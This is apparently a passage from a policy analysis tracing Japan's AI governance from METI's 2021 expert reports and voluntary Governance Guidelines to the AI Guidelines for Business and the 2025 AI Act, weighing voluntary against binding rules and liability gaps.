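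METI set up an expert group and published its interim report, *AI Governance in Japan*, in January 2021. METI's May slides, *我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0* (2021), quote the Cabinet Office's instruction as the task that led to the report.

The link in the other direction is weaker. The interim report was five months old when ministers adopted AI Strategy 2021, but the strategy's main text does not mention it or commit ministers to METI's conclusions. Ministers had asked for the study, and the text only extends it into fiscal 2021. METI published the revised report on 9 July, four weeks after ministers adopted the strategy.

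### What METI meant by AI governance

The group had 14 members, including law professors, AI developers, an insurer and an auditor, and Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo chaired it. According to METI's *第4回 AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 議事概要* (2020), they were still discussing what "AI governance" meant in December 2020. The term could mean the government controlling companies or companies controlling their own AI. One comment was that companies were writing their own AI rules without knowing what use the rules were.

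METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.0* (2021) defines AI governance broadly, as the design and operation of technical, organisational and social systems by stakeholders to keep the risks of using AI at a level they can accept and to get the greatest benefit from it.

The goal is therefore acceptable risk, which is more realistic than no risk. But the definition doesn't specify whose view counts when stakeholders disagree, such as when a shop likes its AI cameras but its customers don't.

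The experts also supported a risk-based approach, in which the state intervenes more when AI could do more harm. They found broad international agreement on this idea, but much less on how to classify the risks. In 2020 the European Commission had proposed binding rules for high-risk AI and none for the rest. A German commission preferred five levels, from no regulation to a ban. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, objected that splitting AI into only two groups would make the rules too narrow to be effective.

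No government yet had a binding law on AI in general, and most of the binding rules the experts found abroad covered particular uses. Illinois required employers to get applicants' consent before using AI on a video interview. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition, and Canada required an impact assessment for automated decisions in the federal government.

Voluntary guidance was more common, and the experts divided it into two types. Some authors, including MIC, explained AI principles one by one. Others, including Singapore's government, organised their advice around how companies work, such as who is responsible for what and how much people should be involved in a decision. METI later used the second approach, after its experts found that companies had trouble turning a list of principles into management practice.

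### The layers of rules

The experts sorted all these rules into four layers and made proposals for each:

| Layer | Contents | Proposal for Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | AI principles, such as the Social Principles and those of the OECD | Use the existing principles as shared goals |
| Rules for all sectors | Guidelines, binding regulation, international standards | Write a voluntary guideline for companies and help lead work on standards; no binding requirements for now |
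| Rules for specific targets | Rules for one use, one sector or the government's own AI | Respect existing rule-making in sectors such as cars and health care; consider guidance for the government |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Checks on companies, penalties, compensation | Survey how companies use the guideline; study liability further |

The voluntary guideline was meant to fill a gap between the first layer and companies' daily work. Members of one industry group had tried to turn AI principles into internal rules and concluded that they needed something more practical in between.

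### The case against binding rules

METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021) concluded that binding requirements for AI across all sectors were unnecessary "at the moment". One reason was that lawmakers struggle to keep up with AI, and detailed rules can block useful products. The report favored agreeing on goals and letting companies, which know most about their own systems, work out how to reach them.

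The experts also argued that the same technology can be harmless in one place and intrusive in another. A phone's owner can choose whether to use face recognition to keep strangers out, but people who walk past cameras all over a city have no such choice. The experts therefore wanted any future rules to apply only to carefully chosen uses, after an assessment of benefits and risks, and opposed regulating a technology as such.

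The report's evidence for its conclusion was thinner. It consisted of industry's views, largely from comments to the European Commission in 2020, and the Consumer Affairs Agency's plan to improve public understanding with a handbook on AI.

The experts themselves reported that many of the companies and industry groups accepted regulating high-risk AI if the scope was narrow. Comments on rules for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance by their faces or other features, were generally favourable. Binding rules for all AI were the only option with no support. The comments are a good argument against that option, but a weak one against binding rules for high-risk AI alone. The experts also acknowledged that the handbook would help only if companies gave consumers enough information.

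The experts made an exception for "some specific areas". Cars and medicine already had binding rules, and their regulators had long experience judging safety. Japan had revised its road laws for automated vehicles, for example, and doctors remained responsible for the final decision even when AI helped with a diagnosis. The experts wanted rules on AI in these sectors to build on such laws.

### What changed between January and July 2021

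METI asked for comments on version 1.0 and received 18 in four weeks. It summarised them, with replies, in *「我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2021).

One criticism was that the group lacked a consumer's point of view, although consumers worried about discrimination through profiling. METI responded by adding the presidents of two consumer organisations. The group grew to 19 members, and two of the other new members came from AIST, the national research institute that produced the machine learning quality guideline.

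Another comment led to a weaker passage on privacy. The clearest example in version 1.0 of a use of AI that might need firm limits was cameras watching large numbers of people across a city. The experts had written that these might need restrictions, even when the purpose was to prevent crime. The commenter suggested operational guidelines that would protect privacy without losing the social benefits of new technology. METI replied that it would consider guidelines for particular fields in future, but version 1.1 already follows the comment closely. It refers to operational guidelines and social benefits, and no longer uses the word "restrictions".

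The European Commission proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021, between the two versions of METI's report. The proposal divided AI systems into four groups: unacceptable, high-risk, subject to a duty of transparency, and posing little or no risk. The experts added it to their survey of foreign rules and compared it with existing good practice. They found that its training data requirements resembled parts of AIST's guideline, and that its robustness requirement was close to advice from a Japanese consortium on AI quality. The main difference was that the European requirements would be compulsory.

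None of this changed the experts' conclusion, and both versions reject binding requirements across sectors in the same words. But the experts called for Japan's approach to fit with other countries' approaches, because Japanese companies wanted to sell AI abroad. A company with customers in Europe might have to meet European requirements whatever Japan decided.

### What the Governance Guidelines ask of companies

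METI published the voluntary guideline, *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.0* (2021), on the same day as the revised report. It also opened a consultation that day, according to Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Published Governance Guidelines for the Practice of AI Principles (Version 1.1)*. METI published the final version, *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1* (2022), on 28 January 2022.

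The guidelines are for companies that develop or operate AI systems, and partly for those that supply data. They contain 21 action targets, which form a cycle of six steps:

1. **Analyse the situation.** The company looks at the possible harms and benefits of its AI, how far society accepts such uses, and whether it has enough skill and experience.
2. **Set goals.** It considers adopting its own AI policy, or uses the Social Principles instead. If it sets no goals because the risks are minor, it should be ready to explain why.
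3. **Design a management system.** It checks its AI systems against the goals, trains staff, shares information with other companies and prepares for incidents.
4. **Put the system into practice.** It keeps records, monitors AI systems in use and considers publishing information about its AI governance.
5. **Evaluate.** People who did not design or run the management system check whether it works. The company also considers asking outsiders.
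6. **Analyse the situation again.** It repeats the first step and, if necessary, changes its goals.

Under what METI calls "agile governance", a company that misses its goals redesigns its management system. It may also need new goals if technology or public opinion has changed.

The most important task in the third step is gap analysis, in which staff look for differences between an AI system and the company's goals, then judge how severe, widespread and frequent any resulting harm would be. If the harm is unacceptable, they reconsider how to build or use the system. At least some of the people involved should come from outside the project. METI warns companies not to stop a project simply because they have found a gap.

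An appendix lists questions developers can ask in the analysis, such as whether they have enough data on every attribute that matters, or whether they have offered the customer a system that is easier to explain but less accurate.

One of METI's hypothetical examples shows how this could help. A company develops AI systems for customers who use them to provide services. Under its contracts, the customer is responsible for accidents in operation unless the developer is at fault. Near the end of one project, the developer notices risks in the way the customer will use the system. It tells the customer that the project needs a redesign, and the developer has to pay part of the cost. Afterwards, it draws up its own gap analysis, based on industry practice and METI's questions, and shares it with customers. Doing the analysis early makes later negotiations easier.

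Here the developer has a commercial reason to follow the guidelines, because it loses money when it finds a problem late. That reason is weaker when the harm falls on someone outside the contract. For example, a job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment system may never learn what happened, and neither the developer nor the employer has to pay for the mistake.

### Whether voluntary rules are enough

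The public comments on version 1.0 included a demand that METI make the guidelines binding. They also included an argument that companies needed specific indicators to know whether they had met the AI principles, and that they should accept the extra work.

Business generally took the opposite view. JEITA, the electronics industry association, supported voluntary guidance in its *「我が国の AI ガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI 社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」に関する意見* (2021) because AI was still developing and suppliers were already making their own efforts. But it wanted METI to be as specific as the European Commission's white paper and to make clear who should apply the guidance. Some companies had told the experts that even a voluntary checklist might become compulsory in practice.

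METI told the critics that after publishing the guidelines, it would look for ways to make them more effective. The experts had already admitted that companies might have too little reason to use them. They suggested publicizing the business benefits, or giving companies that respected AI principles extra points on their bids for government AI contracts. They also thought METI could survey companies, but only "loosely", because the guidelines were not binding.

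This flexibility makes sense because a small company with one low-risk product doesn't need the committees of a large manufacturer. But size is a poor guide to risk. One commenter pointed out that a start-up with very sensitive data could be more dangerous than a large company, and METI responded by asking companies to assess each project separately. Careless companies, which most need to do this assessment, can still ignore the request.

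The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), an industry body, raised a different problem in its July 2021 report, *AI Governance Ecosystem*. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, who chaired the study group behind it, explained its background at a meeting that September. According to JDLA's *「AIガバナンスとその評価」研究会（第Ⅱ期）第1回 開催報告* (2021), Japanese industry often has long supply chains, in which businesses sell to each other before anything reaches a consumer. One company may supply the data, another the model and a third the service, so JDLA argued that no single company could answer for the whole AI system.

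METI's experts knew of this argument and cited a 2020 article by Ema and Takashi Matsumoto, who contrasted such chains with companies like Google that can do everything themselves. The Governance Guidelines ask companies to share information and divide the work of managing uncertainty among themselves, so that the overall harm is as small as possible. In another of METI's examples, a company that bought its AI system from a developer realises that users will come to it first for an explanation, whoever is legally liable.

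This is a reasonable answer for partners who trust each other and have good contracts, but it offers less to people outside the chain who are harmed. The experts quoted a warning from another METI study group that victims might get no compensation under ordinary negligence law if it was unclear who was at fault. Product liability law was also limited in scope, and an AI provider might not have enough money to pay. The experts left the question of compensation for later.

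### From the guidelines to the AI Act

In May 2023 the government's AI Strategy Council called for "guardrails" against AI's risks, but it also wanted to promote the technology's development and use. In April 2024 METI and MIC issued the AI Guidelines for Business, which combined MIC's earlier guidelines for developers and users with METI's Governance Guidelines. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (飯野 2024) traces this history for METI.

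The new guidelines kept the voluntary, risk-based approach. Version 1.2 appeared on 31 March 2026. The OECD describes this version in its catalogue of AI policies, in an entry that still has the 2021 report's Japanese title, *我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver.1.1*.

The government also reconsidered legislation. In February 2025 a Cabinet Office study group published an interim report that kept the sector-by-sector approach. CSIS (2025), an American think tank, saw this as a step back from regulation and a very different vision from that of two Japanese reports in the first half of 2024. Japan's present policy therefore did not develop steadily from the 2021 report.

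An AI bill followed in the same month, according to a timeline in CSIS slides (2025), and parliament passed it in May. The AI Act mainly promotes the research, development and use of AI. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the act sets no fines for them. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, then give guidance and advice.

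The Act also requires a guideline under Article 13 on the proper development and use of AI, and a basic plan for AI policy as a whole. The government adopted the guideline on 19 December 2025, and the Cabinet approved the first basic plan later that month.

Much of the 2021 approach has survived. Companies still have voluntary, risk-based guidelines, sector-specific laws still apply, and Japan still has no detailed binding requirements for AI in general. The largest change is in the state's role. In 2021, METI's experts proposed that it do little more than survey how companies used the guidelines. The government now has a legal duty to issue guidance and plan AI policy, and a legal basis for investigating harm. But the Act has no rules on compensation, so people harmed by AI systems still have to rely on general liability law, with the difficulties the experts described in 2021.
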